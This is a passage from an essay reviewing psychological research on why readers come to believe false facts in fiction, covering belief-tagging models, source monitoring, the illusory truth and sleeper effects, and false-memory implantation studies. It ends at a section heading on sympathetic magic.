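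These results count against Spinoza's account and give little support to Descartes's, which predicts damage to both labels. Nadarevic and Erdfelder proposed that people can tag statements as true, as false or not at all, depending on the circumstances. Their conclusions depend on the model's assumptions, but the trivia experiment contradicts Gilbert even without the model.

Street and Kingstone (2016) reached a related conclusion in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes* by changing the answers people could give. Distraction raised the share of "true" answers when people had to choose between "true" and "false", but not when they could also answer "unsure". This suggests that many people who said "true" had no opinion and were making their best guess, which is reasonable if most of what people are told is correct.

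### Checking as part of reading

The opposing view is that readers routinely check incoming text against what they already know, a process called validation. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, pointed out that Gilbert had used nonsense words, an imaginary animal and invented crimes, so people had nothing to check them against. Richter and colleagues also argued that understanding a sentence means building a picture of the situation it describes, which requires knowledge of the world. Readers should therefore notice, without trying to, when a sentence does not fit that knowledge.

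A repeat of the interruption experiment used real statements and 36 students. The students had firm knowledge of some topics (that soft soap is not edible, for example) and little of others, such as whether toothpaste contains sulphur. The screen told them whether each statement was true, and a tone interrupted half of the trials. For false statements on unfamiliar topics, interruption reduced correct answers from 55 to 45 percent. On familiar topics, the drop from 83 to 79 percent fell just short of statistical significance.

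In a second experiment, 38 students read statements on familiar topics but were not told whether they were true. Half had to remember whether each statement was true, and the rest had to memorise the wording. Interrupting the students made no difference, with 82 percent of later answers correct either way. The task they were given made no significant difference either, which suggests that they checked the statements even when it gave them no reason to.

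Both experiments tested people some time after reading. To test for checking during reading, Richter and colleagues showed students sentences one word at a time and asked whether a particular word was spelled correctly. The answer did not depend on whether the sentence was true, but if people automatically reject false sentences, that rejection should interfere with answering "yes". The design resembles the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" if the ink is blue.

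The 32 students took 744 milliseconds on average to answer "yes" after true sentences and 893 after false ones. When the right answer was "no", the difference was only about 46 milliseconds. A further experiment with 37 students presented the words faster, at 300 or 600 milliseconds each. "Yes" took longer than "no" after false sentences (912 against 790 milliseconds), and "no" took longer after true ones (758 against 697). The words in the true and false sentences were equally closely associated in ordinary language, so the students were not merely reacting to odd word combinations.

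This is good evidence that readers detect falsehoods about familiar things quickly and without intending to, but it does not show that they never accept them first. A reader could believe for a fraction of a second that soft soap is edible and still be ready to say "no" by the time the spelling question appears. Richter and colleagues say that their experiments limit Gilbert's model to cases in which people have little relevant knowledge, rather than refuting it. For anyone interested in what a reader believes a week later, this limit matters more than whether the reader briefly accepted the claim.

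Readers check claims against their existing beliefs, which can make the check unreliable. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, studied claims about scientific controversies, such as the false claim that German biomass could already meet all of Germany's demand for fuel. When participants judged the claims directly, they made more errors on false claims that agreed with their position. In the version with spelling questions, participants were slower to answer "yes" after false claims than after true ones when the claims went against their beliefs, but there was no significant difference when the claims agreed with their beliefs. A final experiment with 226 people found the same pattern on both tasks after accounting for participants' knowledge of each topic.

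These results complicate the idea that validation protects people from falsehood, because the participants largely checked whether claims agreed with their own opinions. A reader who already worries about the environment might therefore fail to question a novelist's invented statistic about an environmental disaster that a sceptical reader might question immediately.

### The argument from vigilance

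In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues made a more general argument against automatic acceptance, based on evolution. They argued that people gain a great deal from what others tell them but also risk being misled, because speakers and listeners often have different interests. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them, and listening would eventually stop being worthwhile. Since people still listen, they concluded that listeners must have ways of judging both the speaker and the message, which they called epistemic vigilance.

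Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, developed the argument in the 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. Mercier holds that people compare a message with their existing beliefs and tend to reject it if the two conflict, unless they trust the source or hear a good argument. On this view, people are more often too stubborn than too gullible.

Evolution can also be used to argue that people accept a claim before they check it. Gilbert and colleagues suggested that understanding language may have developed from perception, and an animal that doubted what it saw, such as a charging rhinoceros, would not live long. Pantazi and colleagues note that believing what one hears is efficient where most information is accurate. They also cite studies in which people relied on information even after being told explicitly that it was false. Which argument is stronger depends on how often our ancestors met liars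 and how much harm the lies did, both of which are unknown.

Readers who are vigilant about manipulation may also have little reason to notice a false fact in fiction, because it looks like background. A novelist who has a character sail across "the Atlantic, the largest ocean in the world" is not trying to persuade anyone about oceans and gains nothing if readers believe the claim.

### What each view predicts for fiction

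If readers accept claims before checking them, anything that uses up their attention, including the story itself, should make them believe more false claims. A general warning should help little, because readers must still find and reject each false claim. If readers check claims as they read, the false claims they believe should depend mainly on what they already know. They should absorb false claims about unfamiliar subjects, reject absurd ones, and benefit from a warning that identifies the specific error.

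The story experiments give each view some support. General warnings fail, as we would expect if rejecting a claim takes effort. But specific warnings about films work, and Houts found that readers repeat fewer absurd errors than plausible ones. These results suggest that people do check claims, either while reading or during the test.

One way to reconcile the views is to suppose that people lean slightly towards believing an unchecked claim, but that relevant knowledge quickly overrides this. That fits the contrast Richter and colleagues found between familiar and unfamiliar statements, and Gilbert's results with nonsense words, about which people had no knowledge. The results on guessing require a change to this account, however. The tendency to favour "true" may arise after reading rather than during it, when someone has to answer a question and cannot remember whether the claim was true.

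Guessing of this kind is unlikely to explain all leakage from stories, because the false claims in the college story still caused errors when readers had an "Unsure" button. An "unsure" option did, however, remove the effect of distraction with Street and Kingstone's labelled statements.

Stories also mislead people about facts they had previously known, which is the hardest finding for the combined view to explain. Checking as fast and routine as the spelling experiments suggest should catch these errors. Richter and colleagues propose that absorption in a story suspends the checking. That may be right, but checking would then be less routine than their theory implies. Readers may instead check a sentence only against the knowledge it brings to mind. "Soft soap is edible" is only about soap, so it brings to mind what readers know about soap. In a story about a voyage, the size of the ocean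 is a passing detail, and a reader thinking about the ship may not recall what they know about the ocean.

Both additions make the combined view fit the evidence better, but they also make it harder to disprove, so it needs a test it could fail. Researchers could measure what people know, then give them stories with false claims about familiar and unfamiliar subjects, distracting half the readers as they read those claims. The combined view predicts that distraction will increase leakage for unfamiliar facts and make little difference for familiar ones. If distraction increased leakage equally for both, knowledge would not be providing the fast protection that the spelling experiments seem to show.

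## Forgetting that a claim came from a story

According to the lost-source explanation, a reader can recognize the claim about St Petersburg as fiction and still be misled a week later, when the quiz question makes them remember the name but not the novel it came from. If this is right, it matters little how fast people check sentences, because the mistake happens during the quiz.

The explanation relies only on ordinary forgetting, like remembering a joke but not who told it. It also explains why some readers in the 2003 study by Marsh and colleagues thought they had known a story's false facts before the experiment. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) cites that study's finding that soon after reading, people could usually tell which facts had come from the stories, but they were less accurate a week later.

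### Working out where a memory came from

Source monitoring means working out where a remembered item came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the main account of it in 1993, building on earlier work about how people tell real events from imagined ones. They proposed that people judge a memory's origin from its qualities, rather than from a tag like those on the books in the library that Gilbert and colleagues described.

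Suppose someone wonders whether they locked the front door or only thought about it. *Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) explains that memories of real events tend to contain more sights, places and feelings, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. If the person remembers the cold key and the click of the lock, they probably locked the door. People make many of these judgments automatically, but they can also reason them out ("I was on the train when I thought of it, so I can't have been at the door").

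People can misjudge where a memory came from, and may mistake an unusually vivid imagined event for a real one. Appel and Richter argue that fiction makes such errors more likely. Readers who are absorbed in a story, which psychologists call transportation, form memories full of sights, places and feelings, much like memories of real events. They also do little of the reflecting that would later help them trace a claim back to the story.

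### How memories of fiction compare with other memories

In *A comparison of memories of fiction and autobiographical memories*, Yang, Deffler and Marsh (2022) ran three studies comparing people's memories of their own lives with their memories of books, films and television. They compared what the memories contained, what recalling them was like and what purposes they served. Yang, Park and colleagues (2025), summarising this work in *Imagine this*, write that the two kinds of memory share many properties. In the dissertation *Fiction as Autobiography*, Yang (2021) adds that memories of fiction are less vivid and significant on average, but that the difference is one of degree.

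These studies show that a scene from a film can feel much like a scene from one's own past. However, few people confuse the two, and the reader taking the quiz has to make a different distinction, between a sentence in a novel and one in a newspaper or textbook.

Gander and colleagues review research on whether people remember fact and fiction differently. In one experiment, people read similar stories labelled as fact or fiction, and the label made no difference to the imagery or visual perspective in their memories. A similar experiment found no difference in clarity or visual detail. Brain-imaging studies have found some differences between fact and fiction, but Gander and colleagues point out that two of these studies measured activity during reading, so they provide little evidence about memory.

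If memories of fact and fiction have the same qualities, we should expect people to confuse them, which supports the lost-source explanation. But the similarity also complicates that explanation, because people can usually tell what they read in a novel from what they read in a newspaper, and if the qualities are the same, they cannot be using them to do so.

### Three ways to recognise fiction in memory

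Gander and colleagues propose that people can recognise a remembered claim as fiction by reasoning from its content, by identifying its source, or by using a direct link in memory between the claim and the idea of fiction. The Russian story shows how each of these could fail.

Reasoning from content means checking whether a claim fits what one knows about the world. If the story had said that a dragon governs Russia, the reader could reject the claim without remembering its source. But "St Petersburg is the capital" is plausible, so this check won't rule it out unless the reader recalls that the capital is Moscow. The method therefore fails for realistic fiction, including most of the false facts in the experiments.

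Source monitoring means working out where a memory came from. A reader who tries this might remember the novel, or the armchair in which they read it, but they must also know that the book is fiction. The method fails if they remember the claim as coming from a travel guide. It can also fail if they have met the claim many times, since people often remember a fact but forget the occasions on which they heard it. Even correctly tracing a claim to a novel may not show whether it is true, because the same novel may correctly say that St Petersburg stands on the Neva.

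The third method explains how adults know that unicorns are fictional, even though a horse with a horn is physically possible and few people remember where they first heard of one. Gander and colleagues suggest that when people learn about unicorns, they effortlessly form a direct link between the idea of a unicorn and the idea of fiction. A reader might form such a link for a story's hero but not for a passing remark about a capital city. The researchers assume that people treat information as factual unless something indicates otherwise, so a claim with a weak or missing link will later seem true.

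The methods should differ in when distraction harms them:

| Way of recognising fiction | Distraction while reading | Distraction during the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from content | No harm | Harm |
| Automatic source monitoring | Harm | Little or no harm |
| Deliberate source monitoring | Harm | Harm |
| Direct link to the idea of fiction | Harm | Little or no harm |

These are predictions, not results. Distracting people could not show whether they recognise fiction through automatic source monitoring or through the direct link, because distraction should affect both in the same way. Gander and colleagues therefore suggest teaching people true and fictional information from several sources, then testing whether they remember each item's source and whether it was fictional. They predict that the two scores will be unrelated, which seems too strong. They also hold that people sometimes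 recognise fiction by remembering its source, so a weak relationship would fit their framework better.

### When a familiar claim seems true

People may also answer without considering the source. In a typical experiment on the illusory truth effect, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. They then judge the truth of a second set, which mixes some of those statements with new ones, and tend to rate the repeated ones as truer.

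The main explanation for why repeated claims seem truer is that reading a sentence once makes it easier to process the second time, and people mistake this ease for a sign that the sentence is true. Researchers have supported this explanation by reversing the effect, which they did by leading participants to associate ease with falsehood. A newer explanation is that repetition strengthens the connections in memory between ideas, such as "St Petersburg" and "capital", so that the claim seems to fit together better. Both explanations could be right.

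*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that appeared to be missing, the paper estimated the average effect at 0.37 standard deviations, which is small but reliable.

A reader of fiction first meets the claim in the story and then meets it again in the test. This pattern fits the college story experiment by Rapp and colleagues, in which students judged whole statements as true or false. It fits open questions less well, because they give the student no statement to reread. For the same explanation to hold, a student who writes "St Petersburg" would have to be judging by how easily the name came to mind.

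How much repetition makes a statement seem true depends heavily on how people first encountered it. In the studies that Ye and colleagues collected, the effect averaged 0.47 when people had only read or heard the statements and 0.10 when they had judged whether the statements were true. People reading a novel are usually closer to the first group. When something at the first encounter had indicated that a statement was false, the effect was −0.18, meaning that repeated statements seemed less true than new ones.

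That reversal counts against the idea that people routinely forget the label and keep the claim. But many of the labels applied to a particular statement, whereas the word "novel" on a cover applies to a whole book, including its true parts. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. In the film experiments by Butler, Zaromb and colleagues, a specific warning also worked much better than a general one. Perhaps people remember that a claim is false only if they attach that judgment to the claim itself.

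Comparing beliefs after different delays is one way to separate forgetting from ease of processing. *The Trajectory of Truth*, a study that followed the illusory truth effect over time, explains that the effect should grow with delay if people are misled because they forget the source, but shrink if they are misled by ease, since the first reading becomes less recent. Ye and colleagues found average effects of 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. These figures come from different studies with different methods, but they don't show steady growth.

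These experiments are only weak evidence against the idea that people believe false claims from fiction because they forget the claims came from a story. People in the experiments usually have no reason to distrust the list of statements, so forgetting that a statement came from the list doesn't remove a reason to doubt it. A better test would use a source that people distrust.

### The sleeper effect

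During the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield compared the opinions of American soldiers who had seen an army propaganda film with those of soldiers who had not. The difference was larger nine weeks after the film than five days after it. They called this delayed increase in persuasion the sleeper effect, and proposed that people at first discount a message from a source they distrust, then forget the source but remember the message.

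In 1951, Hovland and Weiss tested whether people forget where a claim came from, using articles on subjects such as atomic submarines and antihistamines that they attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. Over time, the trustworthy sources lost influence, while the untrustworthy ones kept theirs or gained slightly. But participants could still remember the untrustworthy sources. Hovland and Weiss therefore changed their explanation from forgetting to dissociation, in which a person still knows who said something but no longer thinks of the source when the subject comes up.

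*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets on the effect. When people had a reason to discount a message, their agreement with it rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations over time. Agreement rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so on average there was no increase relative to them. When the message came from a trusted source, agreement fell by about 0.21 standard deviations.

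Persuasion did increase, by about 0.25 on average, when people learned the reason for doubt *after* the message and were willing and able to think about the message carefully. The reason for doubt also had to be strong enough to cancel the message's influence at first, because people who were persuaded immediately had little room to become more persuaded.

Kumkale and Albarracín also found larger increases in studies where fewer people remembered the reason for doubt, as the forgetting explanation predicts. However, only 11 datasets included this information. In ten of them, fewer than a tenth of participants remembered the reason, so the trend depends heavily on the one dataset in which 36 percent did.

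Ordinary fiction does not meet these conditions. A reader usually knows that a book is a novel before opening it, and Kumkale and Albarracín found no increase in persuasion when the reason for doubt came before the message. Readers also seldom think hard about a passing remark on a capital city. General research on the sleeper effect therefore gives little reason to expect beliefs from novels to grow stronger over time.

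### Beliefs that strengthened after a story

Appel and Richter nevertheless found signs of such growth. They gave 58 people in Cologne a 19-page story called *The Kidnapping*, in which a student's abduction turns out to be a hoax staged by his family and friends. The characters mention 16 facts about the real world, and each reader saw eight in a true version and eight in a false one. Another 23 people read part of an unrelated novel. Half of the participants used a nine-point scale to rate how much they agreed with statements about these facts right after reading, and the other half two weeks later.

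Immediately after the story, false claims moved readers 0.34 points away from the truth, compared with people who had read the other novel. Two weeks later, the shift was 0.61 points. True claims produced no significant change at either time, probably because most readers already agreed with them.

The researchers describe this as a clear sleeper effect, but the evidence is weaker than the two averages suggest. Their significant result was a wider gap between true and false claims, and part of that came from a small rise in agreement with the true ones. The shift for false claims grew by 0.27 points. Based on the reported standard errors, that is only about one and a half times the uncertainty in the difference, which would not normally count as significant. Each average also came from just 29 readers.

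Appel and Richter also asked how certain people were of their ratings. Immediately after reading false claims, readers were less certain than the comparison group, but two weeks later they were about as certain. The researchers concluded that readers had absorbed the claims into their general knowledge. This is reasonable, but the change over time was not statistically significant.

They did not test whether readers had forgotten that the claims came from fiction. As they point out, a simple check would be to remind readers of the story just before they rate the claims. If the beliefs strengthened because readers had forgotten the source, the reminder should remove the increase.

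Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, provide a broader but less direct test by combining 14 studies that compared a story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure, both immediately and later. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, a change too small to count as growth. For beliefs in particular, stories had no reliable advantage at either time.

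This does not replicate Appel and Richter's experiment, because almost all the studies were about health, some of the stories were true, and the messages aimed to persuade. Comparing stories with brochures also cannot detect beliefs strengthening equally after both. Still, if absorption in a story made beliefs strengthen over time in a way that other messages do not, we would expect the advantage of stories to increase, and it did not.

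Research on fake news also gives the idea some support. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that warnings on false articles help only briefly, and suggests that people remember the article after its connection to the warning has weakened. Such a warning can come after the message, as in the studies that Kumkale and Albarracín found most favourable to the sleeper effect, whereas readers usually see a novel's cover before the story.

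### Remembering the story and still giving its answer

The hardest case for the lost-source explanation is a person who says "I read that in the story" and gives the story's answer anyway. Marsh and colleagues' 2003 study comes close to this, because participants knew they were using the stories. Hovland and Weiss similarly found that an untrustworthy source's influence did not decline even when people remembered the source. Their evidence is inconclusive because they combined memory results from conditions that showed the sleeper effect with results from conditions that did not.

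In Appel and Richter's experiment, more than half of the shift in belief found after two weeks was already present immediately after reading. Readers had surely not forgotten a 19-page story they had finished minutes earlier, so forgetting could explain only the later growth, if that growth is real.

Defenders can reply that a reader may know where a claim came from but not think about it while answering, then remember the story as soon as the experimenter asks about the source. This would explain both the immediate errors and the correct source reports. If it is right, asking about the source *before* each answer should greatly reduce these errors. A reader who named the story first and then repeated its false claim would be much harder to explain this way.

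Gander and colleagues' framework suggests that a reader could also believe a false claim from a novel while remembering where they read it. Novels contain many true facts, so remembering the source does not settle whether the claim is false. A reader who knew little about Russia may never have been able to tell that the remark about St Petersburg was invented, and so never stored it as fiction. They remember the novel and assume that its author got the capital of Russia right.

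## False memories created by imagining events

The lost-source explanation should apply especially well to false content that people invent about their own past. An imagined childhood scene can include the person's real kitchen and mother, so it may later feel much like a memory. In one such effect, which psychologists call imagination inflation, imagining an event makes people more confident that it happened.

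### Imagining a childhood accident

Maryanne Garry and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 1996. Participants first filled in a Life Events Inventory, rating 40 childhood events from 1 (definitely did not happen to me) to 8 (definitely did). Two weeks later, they imagined some of the events. For one event, they pictured themselves running to a window, tripping and putting a hand through the glass. The researchers then pretended to have lost the first questionnaires and asked everyone to fill in the inventory again.

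Of the participants who imagined the broken window, 24 percent became more confident that it had happened to them, compared with 12 percent of those who had not imagined it. Imagining raised confidence for every event the researchers tested this way, although most individual ratings did not change.

People can become more confident that an event happened without believing that it did. Someone who moves from 1 to 3 on the scale counts as more confident but still thinks the accident probably never happened. Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews reviewed experiments of this kind in 2017 and concluded that the increases were small and that people usually still thought the event was unlikely to have happened.

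### Imagining simple actions

Researchers can seldom check what happened in a participant's childhood. Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, avoided this problem by testing memory for actions in the laboratory. Participants heard instructions such as "Break the toothpick". They carried out some of the actions, imagined others and only listened to the rest. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined actions one, three or five times, including some new ones. They then said which actions came from the first session and whether they had performed them. The more often they had imagined an action, the more likely they were to say wrongly that they had performed it.

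*Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?* describes a similar experiment on a campus walk. Participants performed familiar and bizarre actions, imagined performing them, watched the experimenter perform them, or imagined the experimenter performing them. Two weeks later, some falsely remembered that an action had happened after imagining it only once. This occurred even with bizarre actions and with actions they had imagined the experimenter performing.

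Imagining an event also means thinking about it, which might be enough to make it familiar. To separate the two effects, *Imagination can create false autobiographical memories* (Mazzoni and Memon, 2003) compared imagining a childhood event with reading about one. The study used a common event, having a milk tooth taken out by a dentist, and a procedure that doctors in Britain did not use, having a nurse take a skin sample from a little finger. One group imagined the tooth extraction and read about the skin sample, and the other group did the reverse. A week later, participants gave higher ratings to the event they had imagined than to the one they had only read about, and more of them reported memories of it. Since nobody had undergone the skin procedure, memories of it could not be real ones that the exercise had brought back.

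### The regression objection

Pezdek and Eddy (2001) argued in *Imagination inflation* that the effect is regression to the mean, a statistical artifact. People's ratings vary a little by chance, so a group chosen for its unusually low ratings will tend to give higher ones the next time. Garry and colleagues had concentrated on events that participants first rated as unlikely, a selection that produces regression.

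Suppose 100 people all think 3 is about the right rating for the broken window, but by chance half of them write 2 and half write 4. A researcher studies only the 50 who wrote 2. When these people rate the event again, about 25 write 2 and 25 write 4. Their average has risen from 2 to about 3, and half of them appear more confident, although nobody has imagined the event. Among the people who first wrote 4, the average would fall to about 3.

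Garry, Sharman and colleagues (2001) disputed each of the four predictions that Pezdek and Eddy had used to tell a real effect from regression, in *Imagination inflation is a fact, not an artifact*. The control condition answers the objection most directly. If the researcher in the example had asked half of the 50 people to imagine the window, regression would have raised the average in both halves by about one point. If the average rose to 3.4 among those who imagined it and 3 among the others, the extra 0.4 would be the effect of imagining. In the 1996 experiment, regression may explain why 12 percent of people became more confident without imagining the window, but it does not explain why twice as many did after imagining it.

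This answer depends on the two groups having started with similar ratings. If the people who imagined the event had rated it lower at first, their ratings would have had further to rise. Assigning events at random makes a large difference unlikely, though small samples can still produce one. Regression to the mean also does not easily explain why Goff and Roediger found more errors after five imaginings than after one. It is a good reason to ignore simple before-and-after comparisons, but it does not explain the whole effect.

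### Getting lost in a shopping centre

Other researchers went further and told people that an invented event really happened. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 participants four short stories about their childhoods, supposedly supplied by a relative. Three were true. In the fourth, the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five, cried, and was rescued by an elderly woman. Participants wrote down what they remembered and then discussed the stories in two interviews. By the end, six participants (25 percent) reported remembering all or part of the false event.

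In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people, having published their plans in advance. They excluded another 63 people whose relatives thought they might really have been lost. The interviewers encouraged participants to imagine and speculate when they could not remember. Coders read the transcripts and classed each account as a full memory, a partial memory or no memory.

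The coders found false memories in 15 percent of participants in the first written survey, 19 percent in the first interview and 35 percent in the second (8 percent full and 27 percent partial). Murphy and colleagues suggest that repeated imagining caused the rise. But reports of true events also rose, from 75 to 87 percent, so some of the increase may come from more prompting or from participants becoming more willing to call a vague impression a memory. No group went through the interviews without imagining, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

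The false memories were also weaker than the true ones. On a ten-point scale, participants rated the clarity of the false event at 3.2 on average, compared with 6.1 for true events. When the researchers revealed that one of the four stories was invented, 85 percent correctly picked the shopping trip. Some may have done so by elimination, because the true stories were often ones their families had retold.

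In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) applied a single coding scheme to 423 reports from earlier experiments. They classed 11 percent as "robust" false memories, 11 percent as full and 9 percent as partial, about 30 percent in total. The rate reached 46.1 percent when the suggestion contained personal details and came with an imagining exercise but no photograph. This fits the idea that imagining helps create false memories, although the studies also differed in other ways.

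### The dispute over how common false memories are

Brewin and Andrews argued in their 2017 review that people form full false memories much less often than the headline rates suggest. They estimated that implantation experiments produced some experience of remembering in 47 percent of participants, but a full memory in only 15 percent.

In *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), Andrews and Brewin rechecked the Irish transcripts for six details of the suggested story, including being lost, crying and meeting an elderly woman. The 43 people whom coders had judged to have a false memory clearly recalled an average of 1.47 of the six details. Twenty percent of those judged to have a full memory and 58 percent of those judged to have a partial one did not recall being lost. About half described experiences that may have been real, such as getting lost somewhere else.

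Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, explain how Andrews and Brewin then reduced the rate from 35 percent to 4 percent of the sample, or about five people. Andrews and Brewin excluded participants who might really have experienced the event, required a minimum number of core details, and considered whether participants said they remembered the event.

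In *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025), Wade and colleagues replied that people build all memories partly from general knowledge and other experiences. A false memory may therefore contain pieces of a real one, such as a supermarket where the participant once lost sight of a parent. Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, objected to the list of six details. According to the summary of their reply in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025), none of the participants with full memories mentioned being five years old, one of the six. People seldom state their age when describing a memory, so leaving it out is poor evidence that they did not remember. Counting details also gives a person's age as much weight as the fact of being lost.

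The critics are right that someone who does not recall being lost has not formed a memory of being lost, whatever else they recall about the shop. But the 4 percent figure is probably too low, because a memory that draws on a real experience is still false if the person attaches it to an event that never happened. The coding is also uncertain. Szojka and colleagues point out that coders agreed only moderately in the original analysis and, for some details, even less in the reanalysis.

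How researchers coded the transcripts made an even larger difference in a 2015 experiment by Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter. They reported that 70 percent of participants developed false memories of committing a crime as teenagers. Other researchers recoded the transcripts, separating false memories from mere belief that the crime had happened, and found false memories in 26 to 30 percent.

### Finding an event plausible, believing it and remembering it

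Much of this dispute comes from treating three states as one. A person may find it *plausible* that they were once lost in a shop, *believe* that they were, or *remember* it. Most people believe in their own birth without remembering it. The psychologist Jean Piaget could still picture a childhood kidnapping attempt after learning that his nanny had invented it, so people can also remember events they no longer believe happened.

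Just before the participants learned the truth, Murphy and colleagues asked them whether they remembered getting lost. Only 14 percent said yes, fewer than half as many as the coders had counted. Another 52 percent did not remember it but believed it had happened.

*The Effect of Plausibility and Suggested Event Frequency* (Moldoveanu, Shahvaroughi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied how plausible an invented event was. Participants said which of 20 childhood events they had experienced. A week later, the researchers told 103 of them that they had reported an event they had actually denied. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, reports that when the researchers said the event had happened once, up to 52 percent believed they had lost a toy, but only 10 percent believed they had nearly drowned in the ocean. Before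 participants were asked to imagine the event, between 9 and 16 percent of each group had false memories of it, and plausibility made no significant difference to that rate.

| Experiment | Remembered the false event | Believed or accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoboria and colleagues, judged by coders | about 30% | a further 23% accepted it to some degree |
| Murphy and colleagues, judged by coders | 35% | not reported |
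| Murphy and colleagues, participants' own answers | 14% | a further 52% believed it |
| Moldoveanu and colleagues, lost toy or near-drowning | 9–16% before imagining | 52% (toy) and 10% (near-drowning), if suggested as happening once |

None of these experiments gives a separate rate for people who merely found the event plausible. The nearest figure is the 23 percent coded as "accepting to some degree" in the pooled coding, but that category can include people who believed the event happened. Plausibility still matters, because people are unlikely to believe an event happened to them if they think it could not have.

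Moldoveanu and colleagues also had participants imagine the suggested event and found no significant effect on belief. This counts somewhat against imagination inflation, but each group had only 22 to 30 people, and the sample was smaller than planned. The researchers had also told participants that the event was real, which may have left less room for imagining it to increase their confidence.

### Losing the source or trusting it

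The imagination experiments support the lost-source explanation better than the shopping-centre experiments do. Goff and Roediger's participants knew at the time that they were imagining breaking a toothpick, and nobody told them they had really done it. Later they misjudged where the memory had come from. Devitt and colleagues (2016) found further support when they had people imagine scenes that recombined details of their real memories. Even brief imagining made people more likely to mistake these scenes for real events, apparently because the imagined and real events felt similar.

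Source confusion may not be the only cause. Garry and Polaschek (2000), in *Imagination and Memory*, found evidence for both source confusion and familiarity, which also makes repeated statements seem truer. Familiarity could explain a small rise on an eight-point scale, but it explains less well why people report having performed a particular action.

In the shopping-centre experiments, a researcher told participants that a relative had described the event. It was reasonable to believe this, and the 52 percent who believed the event had happened but did not remember it may still have known where they heard about it. Source confusion is needed only to explain why some people went on to remember the event, mistaking a scene they had imagined from the story for one they had lived through.

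*Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) supports this distinction. After the Irish researchers admitted inventing the event, the share of participants who believed it had happened fell immediately from 52 to 7 percent. The share who reported remembering it fell only from 14 to 11 percent, then to 6 percent three days later. Most of those who still reported remembering the event immediately after the admission no longer believed it had happened.

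Greene and colleagues also describe an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and others that used strong suggestion to implant false memories in 56 percent of participants. The researchers then reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story, and explained how false memories form, without yet saying that any particular event was false. The rate of false memories fell to 23 percent, as the lost-source explanation predicts, but about 60 percent still accepted that the event had happened, having been given no reason to stop trusting their parents.

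Readers of fiction know that the author invented the story, and nobody they trust vouches for it, so the high rates of belief in implantation experiments tell us little about novels. The imagination experiments are more like reading fiction, but in most of them people imagine events in their own lives rather than a character's. The campus-walk experiment is the closest to fiction, because some participants misremembered actions that they had only imagined another person performing. A reader who pictures a character's voyage might become slightly more confident that such a voyage took place, though that experiment used a real person in a real place. Belief in the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean is harder to explain this way, because the claim describes no event that a reader could imagine and later mistake for a memory.

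## Acting against what one believes, from sympathetic magic to alief

People with implanted memories are wrong about their own past. In other experiments, people state the facts correctly when asked but act as if something else were true. If they are reporting their beliefs accurately, a false label can change what people do without changing what they believe.

### Cyanide labels and disgusting fudge

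In the early twentieth century, the anthropologists James Frazer and Marcel Mauss described two "laws of sympathetic magic" in the thinking of traditional societies. Under the law of contagion, objects that have touched keep sharing properties. Under the law of similarity, acting on a likeness affects the thing it resembles, so damaging a portrait harms the sitter. *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* (Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff, 1986) found that Americans also behave in many ways as if these laws were true.

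In one of their experiments, participants ate a square of good chocolate fudge. The researchers then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge on separate paper plates, one shaped like a disc or muffin and the other like realistic dog feces. Participants knew that only the shape differed, but they were strikingly reluctant to eat the feces-shaped piece.

In another experiment, participants watched someone pour sugar into two bottles. They then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which to label as sodium cyanide. Afterwards they were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle labelled as cyanide. They could not have taken the label as information about the contents, because they had put it there themselves. Rozin reported that they knew the reluctance was foolish but felt it anyway.

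Rozin and colleagues found similar effects with juice that had touched a sterilised dead cockroach and with laundered shirts that a disliked person had worn. People also threw darts less accurately at photographs of people they liked than at neutral faces.

How strongly people express such reluctance depends on what researchers ask. *Head versus heart* (Rozin, Grant and colleagues, 2007) compared people's ratings and preferences with the amount they would pay to avoid an unpleasant contact. People were substantially less likely to acknowledge a magical effect when asked about money. Thinking about a price may make people rely less on their feelings, or they may have the same feelings but be embarrassed to put a price on them.

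Simpson, Anthony and colleagues criticised the method of the original fudge study in *Food-related contextual factors substantially modify the disgust response* (2007). They showed 105 people photographs of edible, inedible and disgusting objects, and of mixed ones such as chocolate shaped like feces. Participants rated how disgusting each object was in general and how disgusting it would be as food. Thinking of the objects as food changed the ratings substantially, so disgust does not depend only on what an object looks like.

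### A label that denies the danger

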